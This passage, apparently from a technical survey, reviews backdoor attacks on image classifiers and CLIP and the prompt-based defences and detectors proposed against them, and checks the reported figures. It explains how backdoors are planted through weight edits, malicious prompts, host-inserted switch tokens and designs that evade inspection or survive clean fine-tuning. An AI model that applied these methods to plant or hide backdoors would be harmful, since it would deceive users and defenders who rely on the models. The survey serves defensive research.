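The published figures overstate robustness because Li and colleagues counted only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. On traffic signs, the model still classified 74.42% of those images correctly under attack, which amounts to only 13% of the whole test set. Li and colleagues also used a single-step attack, and a stronger one would probably leave fewer images correctly classified.

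The proposed improvement, *prompt boundary loosening*, divides the frozen network's outputs into groups and keeps the highest score from each. The label mapping then assigns the new classes to these groups instead of to single outputs. On satellite photographs, the method raised the ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 58.12% to 63.10% and left its robustness almost unchanged, at about 47% of correctly classified images.

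Adversarially training the prompt on top of a robust network had mixed results. On flowers, the share of correctly classified images that stayed correctly classified under attack rose from 34.36% to 53.27%, while clean accuracy fell from 17.70% to 16.16%. On pets, both measures fell slightly. Training took about six times as long.

Inheritance can both help and harm a defender with a suspect model. A malicious supplier could deliver a network that resists adversarial perturbations but also has a backdoor, and an ordinary prompt would probably preserve both. Li and colleagues' experiments used trusted public models, so high robust accuracy in their sense is not evidence of whether a supplier planted a trigger.

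### A backdoor defence under adversarial attack

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their repulsive prompts (RVPT) also protect CLIP from adversarial perturbations. They used a ten-step attack on ImageNet at ε = 8/255 and compared RVPT with Adversarial Prompt Tuning, a 2024 method that trains text prompts against adversarial images.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 4.37% |
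| RVPT | 4.10% |
| Adversarial Prompt Tuning | 13.97% |

Although RVPT stops BadCLIP, it did no better against adversarial perturbations than having no defence. Backdoor robustness did not bring adversarial robustness.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by the features each method removes. Some features help predict the class but change easily under a small, well-chosen perturbation. RVPT keeps them because they lower the clean loss. Adversarial training produces images on which these features mislead the model, so the model learns to rely on them less.

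Besides the trigger, Zhang and colleagues measured resistivity to slight random noise, blur, colour changes and mirror images. RVPT made CLIP's features more stable under all of these changes. But none of them is chosen to do the most harm, so the measurements don't show whether RVPT resists a PGD attack, which can defeat a model that is stable under random changes.

The 13.97% deserves some caution, partly because Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they ran the attack through the prompts. A better-aimed attack could only lower RVPT's 4.10%, so the conclusion about RVPT would change little, but it could reduce the other method's lead. The attack also seems to have been weak. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 0.2% for undefended CLIP on ImageNet, using the ViT-B/32 encoder (RVPT's default) and an attack with the same number of steps but only an eighth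 of the budget.

### The missing reverse test

None of these papers reports the opposite experiment, in which a defender adversarially trains a prompt on a backdoored model and then measures the attack success rate. It is therefore unknown whether an adversarially robust prompt gives any protection against backdoors.

The closest evidence comes from the weight repairs described earlier. In *GARD*, the training perturbations had to match the trigger's shape, and in *InverTune*, adversarial examples removed much less of the BadCLIP backdoor than a reconstructed trigger did.

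A prompt trained against small perturbations might therefore weaken faint triggers but do much less against patches. It could also do worse than these weight repairs against both kinds of trigger, because a prompt is less flexible. A researcher could test this by keeping RVPT's prompt design and 16 images per class but replacing the repelling loss with adversarial training. Testing BadCLIP's patch and BadVision's faint whole-image trigger separately would show whether any benefit depends on the trigger's shape.

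### A backdoor planted by the defender

In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang and colleagues plant their own backdoor in CLIP and use it to detect adversarial perturbations. Its "trigger" is a direction in the model's activations instead of a pattern in the image.

1. The defender runs 1,000 ImageNet images and their adversarial versions through CLIP, and averages the difference in activations at the sixth layer.
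2. From this difference, the defender keeps the part that lies in directions clean images hardly use. This is the trigger direction, t.
3. The defender chooses an output direction y that clean images also hardly use, and edits one of the layer's weight matrices, W:

   W′ = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖²

4. For each new image, the defender measures the layer's output along y. If it exceeds a threshold, the defender adds a small correction to the image, of at most 4/255 per pixel, to move its features away from their current values and then towards those of clean images.

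The edit adds y · (t · h) / ‖t‖² to the layer's output for an activation h. Clean activations have almost no component along t, so the added term is close to zero. Adversarial perturbations tend to push activations along t, which makes the term large. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that only 5% of clean calibration images exceed it.

In tests on 16 datasets with CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder and a ten-step attack at ε = 1/255, the method raised average robust accuracy from 1.0% to 52.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 63.6% to 61.1%. R-TPT reached 51.2% robust and 63.3% clean accuracy in the same tests, but took nearly six times as long per image.

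An attack that also tried to keep the response below the threshold reduced robust accuracy on ImageNet from 39.6% to 27.2%. Its objective covered the edited model and the detector but not the correction in step 4, so a fully adaptive attack might reduce accuracy further.

This method changes weights and uses no prompt. Wang and colleagues did not test it on a model that an attacker had backdoored, and their work does not show that resistance to adversarial perturbations brings resistance to triggers. The detector responds to the average effect of adversarial perturbations, and a trigger may affect the activations differently. Any backdoor already in the model would also remain.

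The edit itself is more relevant to prompt defences, because it shows how easily someone can plant a backdoor in directions that clean images hardly use. Wang and colleagues computed it in 2.70 milliseconds and took the idea from earlier methods for inserting malicious backdoors. A hostile supplier could calculate t from a trigger instead of from adversarial perturbations. The edit is a close real counterpart to the invented hidden unit in the threshold example, and RVPT's losses would likewise do little to make the prompt suppress such a backdoor.

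### Capacity, training threat and base model

Prompt capacity limits robustness to adversarial perturbations. ADAPT's prompts did worse than full adversarial training of the same model, and 96 tokens did better when Eskandar and colleagues spread them over several layers. But more trained values alone are not enough. Ten separately trained borders did worse than one, and C-AVP improved on both only after Chen and colleagues changed the training losses.

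What the prompts were trained against explains other failures. With the same number of prompt values on the same frozen model, ordinary adversarial training reached 3.04% robust accuracy and ADAPT reached 38.27%, because only ADAPT trained against perturbations computed through the prompts. RVPT's prompts likewise have enough capacity to stop BadCLIP, and they fail against adversarial perturbations at least partly because they were never trained against any.

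In Li and colleagues' experiments, ordinary prompts were robust only when the frozen base model was already robust, and that robustness came with lower clean accuracy. A defender who has to use a suspect model cannot choose how robust it is to begin with.

A prompt's limited capacity may be less of an obstacle against backdoors than against adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is different for every image, whereas a backdoor attacker reuses one trigger function, which often affects the features similarly across images. The failure of a single border prompt against adversarial perturbations in 2022 is therefore weak evidence that a single prompt cannot stop a trigger. RVPT uses one set of prompts for all images and stops six known attacks, so for those attacks the training signal mattered more than the number of prompts.

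## Prompts used to detect a backdoor

A defender who detects a backdoor can reject the model, prompt or image that carries it instead of removing the backdoor. A prompt that is too weak to repair a model can still help detect its backdoor.

### Rejecting a model, a prompt or an input

Rejecting a model before anyone uses it takes a single decision and removes the whole threat, but the defender then needs another model. A rejected prompt is easier to replace, since the defender can keep the frozen model and train a new prompt. In their work on malicious prompts, Huang and colleagues found that a detector can judge a pixel prompt from its pixels alone.

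*BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) screens each incoming image. It uses a language model to write two kinds of text for each class. One describes the class, and the other names it and adds an irrelevant sentence. An ordinary image's similarity to the text changes a lot between the two, but a triggered image's changes less, so the defender rejects images with a small total difference across classes. The method needs only CLIP's embeddings and trains no prompt.

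Input detectors work best when the model has a backdoor. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unseen*, measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored item as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Two input detectors scored 0.81 and 0.79 on a model with a BadNets backdoor, but 0.45 and 0.51 on a clean model. Missing a trigger in a clean model is harmless because the trigger has no effect, but any image the detector rejects there is rejected needlessly. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the model first, and screening inputs only if the defender must use a model that fails the check.

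### How BProm tests a model

The detector BProm decides whether to reject a suspect model by using a pixel prompt to adapt it to an unrelated task and examining how the prompted model behaves. The defender can only send images to the suspect model and read the class probabilities. The defender needs some clean images from the model's original task and a labelled dataset for the new task, usually STL-10.

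1. The defender trains 20 reference models on the clean images from the original task, ten normally and ten with a backdoor. One kind of attack, such as BadNets, is enough.
2. For each reference model, the defender learns a prompt that makes it classify STL-10 images. This uses gradients, since the defender has these models' weights.
3. The defender learns a prompt for the suspect on the same task, with a search method that needs only the model's outputs.
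4. The defender sends the same prompted test images through every model and joins each model's output probabilities into one long vector.
5. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns to separate the clean reference models' vectors from the backdoored ones. It then classifies the suspect's vector.

Huang and colleagues explain the method through *class-subspace inconsistency*. A classifier divides its feature space into regions, one for each class. In a clean model, the region for dogs may border the one for cats but lie far from the one for trucks. A backdoor requires a short route from every class to the target, so the target's region borders all the others. The prompt must map each STL-10 class to one of these regions without changing them. This is harder in a backdoored model because the layout is distorted, so the prompted model is less accurate.

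Accuracy fell as the backdoor grew stronger. With one, two and three target classes, backdoored CIFAR-10 models reached 32.9%, 24.3% and 23.4% accuracy on STL-10. For a Blended backdoor, accuracy fell from 53.0% to 39.9% when the attacker poisoned 20% of the training images instead of 5%. But none of these comparisons includes a clean model, and simple pixel prompts give low accuracy on clean models too. The reference models are therefore essential for showing what accuracy to expect. The forest may also use differences unrelated to the proposed explanation, so good detection does not confirm it.

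### What BProm detected and missed

Huang and colleagues used 30 clean and 30 backdoored suspects. The table averages the AUROC over four to eight attacks.

| Suspect's original task | Suspect model | Mean AUROC | Lowest for any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 0.983 | 0.933 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.979 | 0.900 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.957 | 0.830 |
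| CIFAR-10 | Swin transformer | 0.937 | 0.800 |

The paper's text gives different averages for two of these rows (0.899 for Tiny-ImageNet and 0.9996 for ImageNet), but the averages in the table follow from the individual results.

BProm's AUROC against the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.667 with two reference models to 0.874 with ten and 1.000 with 20. An earlier detector, MNTD, used 256 reference models and scored 0.955. Preparing BProm with 20 ResNet-18 models took 4.8 hours.

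BProm has trouble detecting *all-to-all* backdoors, which send each class to a different wrong class, because no single region then has to border all the others. Its scores were also lower, down to 0.78, against *clean-label* attacks, which poison only images of the target class and leave their labels correct. The choice of new task can matter too. When Huang and colleagues replaced STL-10 with house numbers, BProm did no better than chance (0.500) at finding WaNet in traffic-sign models, although it still scored 0.967 on CIFAR-10 models.

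The results for lightly poisoned models conflict. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, a Blended backdoor had an ASR of 99.6%, but BProm's AUROC was only 0.607. In the main experiments, the listed poisoning rate for the same attack is lower, at 0.3%, yet the AUROC is 1.000. Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The BProm paper counts clean-label attacks and attacks with low poisoning rates as adaptive, but in neither case did the attacker optimise the backdoor against BProm. The paper also tests only ordinary classifiers, so BProm's performance on CLIP is unknown.

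### Inspecting a prompt-tuned CLIP

*CLIP-Inspector* covers the case where a customer pays a provider to adapt CLIP. The provider trains a small network that generates a text prompt for each image, and can plant a backdoor in that network while leaving CLIP's encoders clean. The method tests the delivered model as a whole, but a customer who rejects the model can keep CLIP and replace only the prompt network.

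The inspector needs the model's weights, a list of possible target classes and 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to none of them. These *out-of-distribution* images are enough because the backdoor sends even unfamiliar images to the target class. For each class, the inspector reconstructs a trigger in 32 steps, then records how often it sends other images to that class and the lowest loss reached during the search. The inspector flags the model if one class has both an unusually high success rate and an unusually low loss.

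The test used 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. *CLIP-Inspector* classified 47 correctly, with an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, a later inversion method. It caught 38 of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean ones. Flagging every model would have given 40 correct answers, so the small number of false alarms matters. All three errors occurred on tasks where the model struggled with new classes: aircraft types, textures and satellite photographs.

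*CLIP-Inspector* identified the right target class in eight of ten models attacked by WaNet with its noise mode, though the warp was weaker than in the original attack. WaNet might be expected to evade the method because it warps the image, while the method reconstructs triggers as added pixels. *CLIP-Inspector* also flagged three models with backdoors in the image encoder.

The reconstructed triggers evidently activated the real backdoors. Retraining the prompt network with them (the repair described earlier) cut the average ASR from 84.4% to 6.1%. Retraining with a trigger reconstructed for the wrong class cut it only to 47.0%, and retraining with clean images alone cut it only to 64.6%.

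The list of candidates always included the true target, which a real defender may not know. Checking 50 classes took less than an hour on one A100 graphics card, so checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes could take up to 20 hours.

### An attack designed to avoid inspection

*CLIP-Inspector* also tests its detection method against an attacker who knows how it works. This attacker tries to make the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger, so that an approximate reconstruction won't activate it. The attack builds on BadCLIP by Bai and colleagues, which is different from the attack of the same name used to test RVPT.

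The paper reports that the inspector still found eight of the ten backdoors. It excludes the model for the UCF101 dataset from that count because the reconstructed trigger worked on fewer than half the images (31.0%). But it counts the model for the texture dataset as detected, though that trigger also worked on fewer than half (31.5%). Applying the same rule to both leaves seven out of ten.

Evading inspection lowered the attack's average ASR from 99.0% to 64.1% on the classes used in training, and from 96.7% to 48.0% on new ones. The paper concludes that any attempt to avoid detection would harm the attack, but a test of one strategy can't show that.

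RVPT and CBPT have no published test of this kind. Retraining the prompt network reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 4.2%, but retraining changes the component that contains the backdoor, and RVPT cannot change that component.

### Separating the trigger from the object

A defender can also use prompts to find poisoned images before training a model on them. Stein, Mahyari and colleagues (2025) do this with a clean, frozen CLIP in *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense*. Their method, DBOM, identifies both the trigger and the object in an image, such as a white square on a stop sign.

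DBOM has a repository of 20 learned visual prompts, each with a *key*, a learned vector used to look it up. It compares the image's features with every key and retrieves the two prompts whose keys are closest, one meant to represent the trigger and the other the object. Training matches the retrieved prompts to a text description of the correct pair of trigger and object. At test time, DBOM compares the image with descriptions of all the possible pairs and selects the best match.

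Two extra losses are meant to make the prompts specialise. One favours the trigger's key over the object's. The other should make the two keys dissimilar, but the published formula, max(0, 0.5 − cosine similarity), penalises them for being too different. This may be a misprint.

Stein and colleagues tested DBOM with six triggers on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. It recognised over 98% of the triggers, and identified 97.3% and 95.5% of trigger-object pairs missing from its training data. These pairs were new combinations of familiar triggers and objects, and DBOM cannot yet discover a new kind of trigger. *Proactive Adversarial Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the team's earlier method, which used learned text prompts to label images as clean or backdoored. On triggers left out of training, its accuracy averaged about 86%, but was only 59% to 60% for small BadNets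 pixel patterns, where guessing would give 50%.

In tests with 5% to 15% of the images poisoned, DBOM reportedly found 95.5% to 98.8% of the poisoned images, and at least 98% of the images it flagged were poisoned. The second figure is doubtful. For traffic signs with 5% poisoning, the reported accuracy of 98.36% implies 164 errors in 10,000 images. Only about 8 of these can be missed poisoned images, so the other 156 would be clean images that were flagged. About 76% of the flagged images would then be poisoned, not the reported 98.8%. The figures could be right if accuracy also counts naming the wrong trigger as an error, but the competing methods' figures fit a measure that only counts whether images were correctly identified as poisoned or clean.

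DBOM helps someone who is about to train a model on untrusted images. It does not test models that are already trained, and it depends on its own CLIP model being clean.

### Cleaning the image without a learned prompt

CLIPGuard, the method in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, also needs only query access but learns no prompt. It repairs suspicious images instead of refusing them. It covers one part of the image at a time to find the parts that most affect CLIP's embedding, divides those parts into segments, and paints over any segment whose removal sufficiently changes both the embedding and its match to the text.

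Against attacks with a single target class, CLIPGuard reduced the ASR from 97.46% to 4.87% and clean accuracy from 58.95% to 57.76%, averaged over three attacks on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. CLIPGuard took about a second per image.

The paper does not compare CLIPGuard with any prompt defence. It describes one of its baselines, PAR, as adapting prompts, but PAR fine-tunes CLIP's weights. Some baseline figures may not be new measurements, since the results for Blended, both with no defence and after CleanCLIP, match those of Singh and colleagues. The paper also reports no adaptive attack. Its results therefore do not show whether a learned prompt is better or worse than cleaning each image.

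### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms if few models have backdoors. In its main test, *CLIP-Inspector* caught 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. If a company screened 1,000 models, 20 of them backdoored, a detector with these error rates would flag about 19 backdoored models and 98 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
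|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Clean | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 117 | 883 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 117 flagged models, or 16%, have a backdoor. In the original test, 38 of 39 flagged models did, because four-fifths of the models were backdoored. If π is the share of models with backdoors, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of clean models it flags, then

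share of alarms that are correct = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

In this example, the detector could flag no more than about 1.9% of clean models if at least half its alarms were to be correct. *CLIP-Inspector*'s test cannot show whether it meets that standard, because one false alarm among ten clean models is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 44%. Even a perfect AUROC with 30 clean models, as BProm achieved on CIFAR-10, would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

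Some false alarms may also recur when the test is repeated. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, found features in OpenAI's official CLIP that behave like backdoors although nobody planted them. Their detector searches for text triggers and needs a separate step to filter these features out. If CLIP also has natural features that act like image triggers, many clean models derived from it could set off the same false alarm.

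The screening is still useful because it reduces the share of backdoored models from 2% before screening to about 0.1% among those that pass. The company also doesn't have to discard the models it flags. It could give them a slower second test, or repair them all if the repair lowers the accuracy of clean models only slightly.

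## Backdoors designed around prompting

The attackers in RVPT's tests planted their backdoors without considering prompts. An attacker who expects the user to prompt the model can hide the backdoor in the prompt, build a model whose backdoor needs a prompt to work, or make the backdoor hard to remove by later training on clean data.

### A malicious prompt for a clean model

In their 2023 work on malicious prompts, Huang and colleagues imagined a company that trains pixel prompts for customers. The customer sends labelled images, and the company returns a border to use with a clean, public model. A dishonest company would train the border v to minimise

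L_clean(v) + λ · [average of −log P(c | B(x), v)]

where c is the target class and λ sets the weight of the attack. The first term keeps clean images in their own classes, and the second sends triggered images to the target.

Huang and colleagues tested this attack, BadVisualPrompt, on three convolutional networks and CLIP, with three datasets each. With one target class, the ASR was at least 99.50% in all twelve combinations. Clean accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 percentage points in eleven of them and by 3.2 points in the other. With three target classes, the ASR was above 95% in eleven combinations and 78.47% in the twelfth.

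A border can therefore make a clean network respond to a trigger that was absent from its training data. This is mildly encouraging for defenders, because it shows that a pixel prompt can change how a model treats a small patch. But the attacker trained the border on images containing the patch, and a defender does not have those images.

### The distance between trigger and prompt

A pixel prompt and a trigger appear in the same image, so their positions can matter. Huang and colleagues moved a trigger diagonally from the corner towards the centre and trained a new malicious border for ResNet-50 at each position.

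| Trigger position | Distance from border | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely on the border | 0 pixels | 100.00% |
| Partly on the border | 0 pixels | 99.95% |
| Inside the border | 26 pixels | 84.08% |
| Near the centre | 54 pixels | 17.76% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 52% and 55%. Other prompt shapes gave similar results, although the ASR fell at different distances. The ASR was still 68.07% at 19 pixels with a stripe along one edge, but only 21.64% at 18 pixels with a square patch in the corner.

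CLIP was an exception, since triggers in the centre worked on it too. Its architecture may explain this, if the CLIP model in these tests had a transformer encoder. A vision transformer lets any patch attend to any other from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first, so distant parts of an image interact only in later layers.

An attacker can recover much of the loss. A larger trigger or more poisoned images raised the ASR for a central trigger on ResNet-50 to only about 33%, and a larger λ reduced accuracy too much. Optimising the trigger's pattern along with the prompt gave an ASR of 61.56% on ResNet-50, over 92% on the other two convolutional networks and 99.94% on CLIP. Some of the ResNet-50 result probably comes from the pattern causing misclassification by itself, because the ASR was already 26.60% with a clean prompt.

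Distance from the trigger may also limit defensive borders. If a border can barely make ResNet-50 respond to a central trigger, it may also struggle to stop a backdoored ResNet-50 from responding to one. Huang and colleagues used only clean base models, so they did not test this. A defender could test it by planting the same backdoor with triggers at several positions and training a defensive border for each.

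### Inspecting the prompt

Huang and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network to recognise malicious borders from their pixels. It classified every test prompt correctly, even when the malicious prompts in its training set all used a trigger in the bottom right corner and those in the test set used other positions. The detector relied on the whole border for clean prompts but on a few small regions for malicious ones, and these regions did not match the trigger's position.

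The detector needed about 60 training prompts to work reliably. Huang and colleagues consider this impractical, because a customer who could train 60 prompts would have no reason to buy one. A website that distributes prompts could train that many, though, and check every prompt it receives. The detector also reached its 100% accuracy against attackers who did not try to evade it.

Other checks had clearer weaknesses. Neural Cleanse, which looks for an unusually small trigger, often reached a verdict that did not match the trigger it reconstructed. In one case it located the trigger but still passed the prompt as clean. STRIP, which overlays other images on an input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, accepted at most 1.35% of triggered images. However, it accepted 87.20% when the attacker used the optimised trigger with an attack success rate of 61.56%, which was less successful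 but much harder to detect.

Removing the backdoor from the border was also difficult. For the convolutional networks, setting the border's smallest values to zero reduced the ASR substantially only after more than 70% of the values had been zeroed, and accuracy fell sharply too. CLIP users can simply drop the border, since CLIP remains accurate on these tasks without it.

### A switch controlled by the host

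Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Prompts Are Secure*, studied a provider who both trains token prompts and runs the model. Their attack, SWARM, adds one prompt token that the provider can insert to switch the backdoor on. Without this token, the model classifies triggered images correctly.

SWARM freezes the model's weights and trains the trigger, the ordinary prompt tokens and the switch token with three losses. The first trains the ordinary tokens so that the model labels both clean and triggered images correctly. The second trains the switch token so that the model assigns triggered images to the target class but still labels clean images correctly. The third keeps the features of clean images nearly the same whether the switch token is on or off.

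Averaged over 17 image tasks, clean accuracy was 61.48% without an attack, 61.50% with the switch off and 59.95% with it on. With the switch off, the model also classified 60.82% of triggered images correctly. With it on, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 97.90%. A customer who tests the service with the switch off will find no backdoor, because the model does not have one then.

Yang and colleagues also let the customer retune the prompts on 1,000 clean images with the weights frozen, using two existing repair methods. This often removed older attacks that they had planted in prompts. On Caltech101, for example, it cut ISSBA's ASR from 89.99% to below 3%. SWARM's ASR stayed above 96%, but the customer never sees its switch token, and the provider can insert it after the repair. The provider's power probably explains this result more than the limits of prompt tuning do.

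In the experiment, adding one token to the 50 ordinary prompt tokens was enough to make the trigger work on the same frozen transformer. But SWARM optimised the trigger together with the tokens, and the underlying model was clean, so the result does not show that a few tokens could disable a backdoor in the weights.

If a user installs a defensive prompt on a hosted model, the host could use the same trick to add a token that restores the trigger's effect. A malicious host could also swap in another model, but one token takes less storage and is easier to remove before an inspection.

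### A prompt that changes with the image

The prompt-learning attack by Bai and colleagues places its backdoor in the network that generates CLIP's text prompts. The trigger changes the image's features only slightly, but this leads the network to generate a very different prompt. A defender who examined only the image encoder would therefore find little wrong. In a plot in *CLIP-Inspector*, the image features of clean and triggered images overlap, while the prompt vectors for triggered images form a tight cluster.

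### A model whose backdoor waits for a prompt

Yang and colleagues (a different team from SWARM's) designed BadBone to attack users who avoid malicious prompts by training their own. The attacker supplies the model's weights but doesn't control how the user trains the prompt. BadBone aims for *co-activation*, meaning the backdoor works only when the input contains both the trigger and a learned prompt.

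The attacker alternates between two steps. In one, the attacker freezes the weights and trains a border prompt on data like the user's, to predict what the user will do. In the other, the attacker freezes that border and fine-tunes the weights on three sets of images:

- triggered images of the user's task, labelled as the target class;
- clean images of the same task, with their true labels;
- images from the model's original training set, with their true labels.

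The user later trains a new prompt on clean images and activates the backdoor without knowing it.

A small change to the earlier threshold example, again with invented numbers, shows how this could work. Suppose a hidden unit outputs max(0, z − 3), the trigger adds 2 to its input z, and the user's prompt also adds 2. Either one alone leaves the unit off, but together they bring the input to 4 and switch it on. Training on clean images cannot correct this because the unit is off for all of them. By simulating the user's training, the attacker can arrange the weights so that a prompt that is good for the task also adds 2 to z.

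Yang and colleagues tested BadBone on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10:

| Measurement | Clean model | BadBone model |
|---|---|---|
| ASR with a prompt | 12.44% | 98.66% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy with a prompt | 51.58% | 91.04% |
| ImageNet accuracy without a prompt | 76.15% | 72.03% |

The backdoored model is far better at the user's task because the attacker trained it on similar images. That makes it attractive to a user who compares several models by their prompted accuracy. However, the model loses four points on ImageNet, which could reveal the attack if the user compares its accuracy with the published figure.

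### How dormant is BadBone?

The evidence that the backdoor is inactive without a prompt is weaker than the evidence that it works with one. When Yang and colleagues put the trigger on ImageNet images and ran them through the unprompted model, it assigned 0.10% of them to the target output, the same share as a clean model.

This test removes the prompt, but it also replaces the CIFAR-10 images with ImageNet images, so the backdoor might depend on the kind of image instead of the prompt. Testing unprompted CIFAR-10 images with the trigger would distinguish between the two explanations. None of the three sets of training images trains the model to ignore a trigger when there is no prompt, so that behaviour would have to be a side effect.

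Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports a 24.16% error rate on triggered ImageNet images for both the clean and the backdoored ResNet-50. But the backdoored model's error rate on ordinary ImageNet images is 27.97%, so the trigger would have to make it more accurate. The paper may have printed the clean model's results twice by mistake.

The backdoor can still work when the user's prompt or data differs from what the attacker simulated. On ResNet-18, the ASR was 97.28% when the user trained a small patch in a fixed position instead of a border. It was 97.64% when the attacker prepared the model with STL-10 instead of CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy was almost the same as a clean model's. When the attacker used face photographs labelled by gender, the ASR was 79.26%, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 11.50%, too low for any user to keep the model. The attacker therefore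 needs to know roughly what the user's task is.

### Six defences against BadBone

Yang and colleagues tested three detectors on six prompted models, two for each of three networks. Neural Cleanse and ABS, another method that reconstructs triggers, classified all six as clean. MNTD trains classifiers to tell backdoored models from clean ones. At least 98% of its classifiers flagged the two models based on BiT, a ResNet variant with more pretraining, but no more than 40% flagged any of the others. The paper gives no result for a clean BiT, so the classifiers may have reacted to that type of network rather than to a backdoor.

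Yang and colleagues say the defences failed because the backdoor was dormant. That cannot explain why the detectors failed, because they examined the model with its prompt in place, when the backdoor was active.

Dormancy better explains why NAD failed. NAD repairs a model by fine-tuning it on clean images, and Yang and colleagues ran it on the unprompted model with ImageNet images, where the backdoor would have had little effect. When they trained a prompt on the repaired ResNet-50, the ASR was 99.10%. A fairer test would have been to repair the model and its prompt together, using images from the user's task.

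Of the two other repairs tested on ResNet-18, D-BR failed to remove the backdoor and ruined the model's accuracy. CLP, which prunes parts of the network, removed the backdoor and left the model with 52.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 54.10% that a clean ResNet-18 scores with the same kind of prompt. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure because the backdoored model had scored 77.52%. But CLP mostly removed accuracy that the attacker had added, so on these figures it deserves more credit than the paper gives it.

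BadBone also relies on the label mapping, because the attacker has to know which output will stand for the target class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may work less well if the user does not choose the recommended mapping. But choosing a mapping from the model's own outputs may not protect the user. The attacker has trained the model to give particular outputs for the user's classes, so the user could well arrive at the attacker's mapping. A mapping chosen in advance would be safer but might make the model much less accurate.

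All these tests used convolutional networks and pixel prompts. Yang and colleagues expect the method to extend to CLIP's image encoder but leave that for later work.

### A backdoor built to survive clean training

Liang and colleagues designed BadCLIP++ to survive further training by the user. Its trigger is a small pattern resembling a QR code, and its poisoned captions mix the original text with a description of the target, which makes them harder to spot. The attack pulls the embeddings of triggered images into a tight cluster near photographs of the target class. If the attacker also controls the training, extra loss terms keep triggered images close to their captions and limit changes to weights that matter for ordinary images.

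On ImageNet, the attack reached an ASR of 99.99% against CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In tests with physical objects, it succeeded 65.03% of the time, while the original BadCLIP never succeeded.

Liang and colleagues tested nineteen defences: four that fine-tune the model, three that detect backdoored models, five that screen inputs, three that filter training data and four that change how the model is trained. They state in the abstract that the ASR remained above 99.90% under all of them. Their own results do not support this:

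| Defence | ASR of BadCLIP++ | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 99.99% | 54.12% |
| CleanCLIP | 99.98% | 54.45% |
| CleanerCLIP | 96.32% | 53.22% |
| RoCLIP (changes the training) | 97.05% | 57.03% |
| SafeCLIP (changes the training) | 0.37% | 15.21% |

SafeCLIP stopped the attack but left the model nearly useless. CleanerCLIP, which had almost eliminated the original BadCLIP, hardly weakened BadCLIP++. However, two of the three data filters found more than half of the poisoned examples, so someone who trains their own CLIP has some defence.

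The strongest results also assume that the attacker controls training. When Liang and colleagues used only the improved trigger, captions and choice of examples, the attack success rate after CleanCLIP was 81.13%. It rose to 99.98% when they added the loss that keeps triggered images close to their captions.

### Why fine-tuning may leave it alone

Liang and colleagues support these results with an argument about gradients. Let u be the vector from the average embedding of other photographs to that of target-class photographs, and let d be the vector from the target-class average to the average of triggered images. In their simplified model, clean training moves embeddings along u, while training that strengthens the backdoor moves them along u + d. The two directions do not oppose each other if

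u · (u + d) ≥ ‖u‖ (‖u‖ − ‖d‖) ≥ 0

which holds whenever ‖d‖ is no larger than ‖u‖. If ‖u‖ = 1 and ‖d‖ = 0.2, for example, the product is at least 0.8. In plain terms, clean training teaches the model that images in a certain region are bananas. If triggered images already lie close to that region, the same training tends to keep them there.

Fine-tuning changes weights instead of embeddings, so the proof needs a stronger condition, ‖u‖ > κ‖d‖, where κ measures how unevenly changes to the weights move embeddings in different directions. With κ = 10, the example no longer meets the condition, because ‖u‖ is 1 and κ‖d‖ is 2. When the condition holds, a small enough step of clean training should not weaken the backdoor, apart from effects of the loss's curvature.

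The cosine between the clean and backdoor gradients averaged only 0.035, an angle of about 88 degrees, and was positive in 75% of batches. Clean training therefore did very little to the backdoor in either direction, much as in the threshold example. For the original BadCLIP, the average was slightly below zero, yet its backdoor largely survived CleanCLIP, so a backdoor evidently does not need aligned gradients to survive.

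### Why this does not settle the case of prompts

The theorem concerns small changes to the backdoored model's weights. A defender might train a prompt instead, and κ could be much larger or smaller for changes to the prompt. Adding dozens of prompt tokens can also change the features substantially before training starts, so the prompted model may not be close to the theorem's starting point.

The training signal matters even more. The theorem compares the backdoor with ordinary clean training, so it is a further reason to expect little protection from ordinary prompts. It does not cover RVPT's repelling loss or training on triggered images with correct labels.

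The closest experiment is a linear probe, which trains a new output layer and also leaves the rest of the model frozen. When Liang and colleagues did this on ImageNet, BadCLIP++ kept an ASR of 87.43%, compared with 76.00% for the original BadCLIP and less than 2% for the other attacks. In a similar test with ViT-B/32, the encoder used for RVPT, the ASR of BadCLIP++ was 98.74%. The trigger therefore remains strong in the frozen features, but a visual prompt can change those features, which a linear probe cannot do.

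None of the nineteen defences tunes a prompt to repair the model. No published experiment appears to have tested a robust prompt against either BadBone or BadCLIP++.

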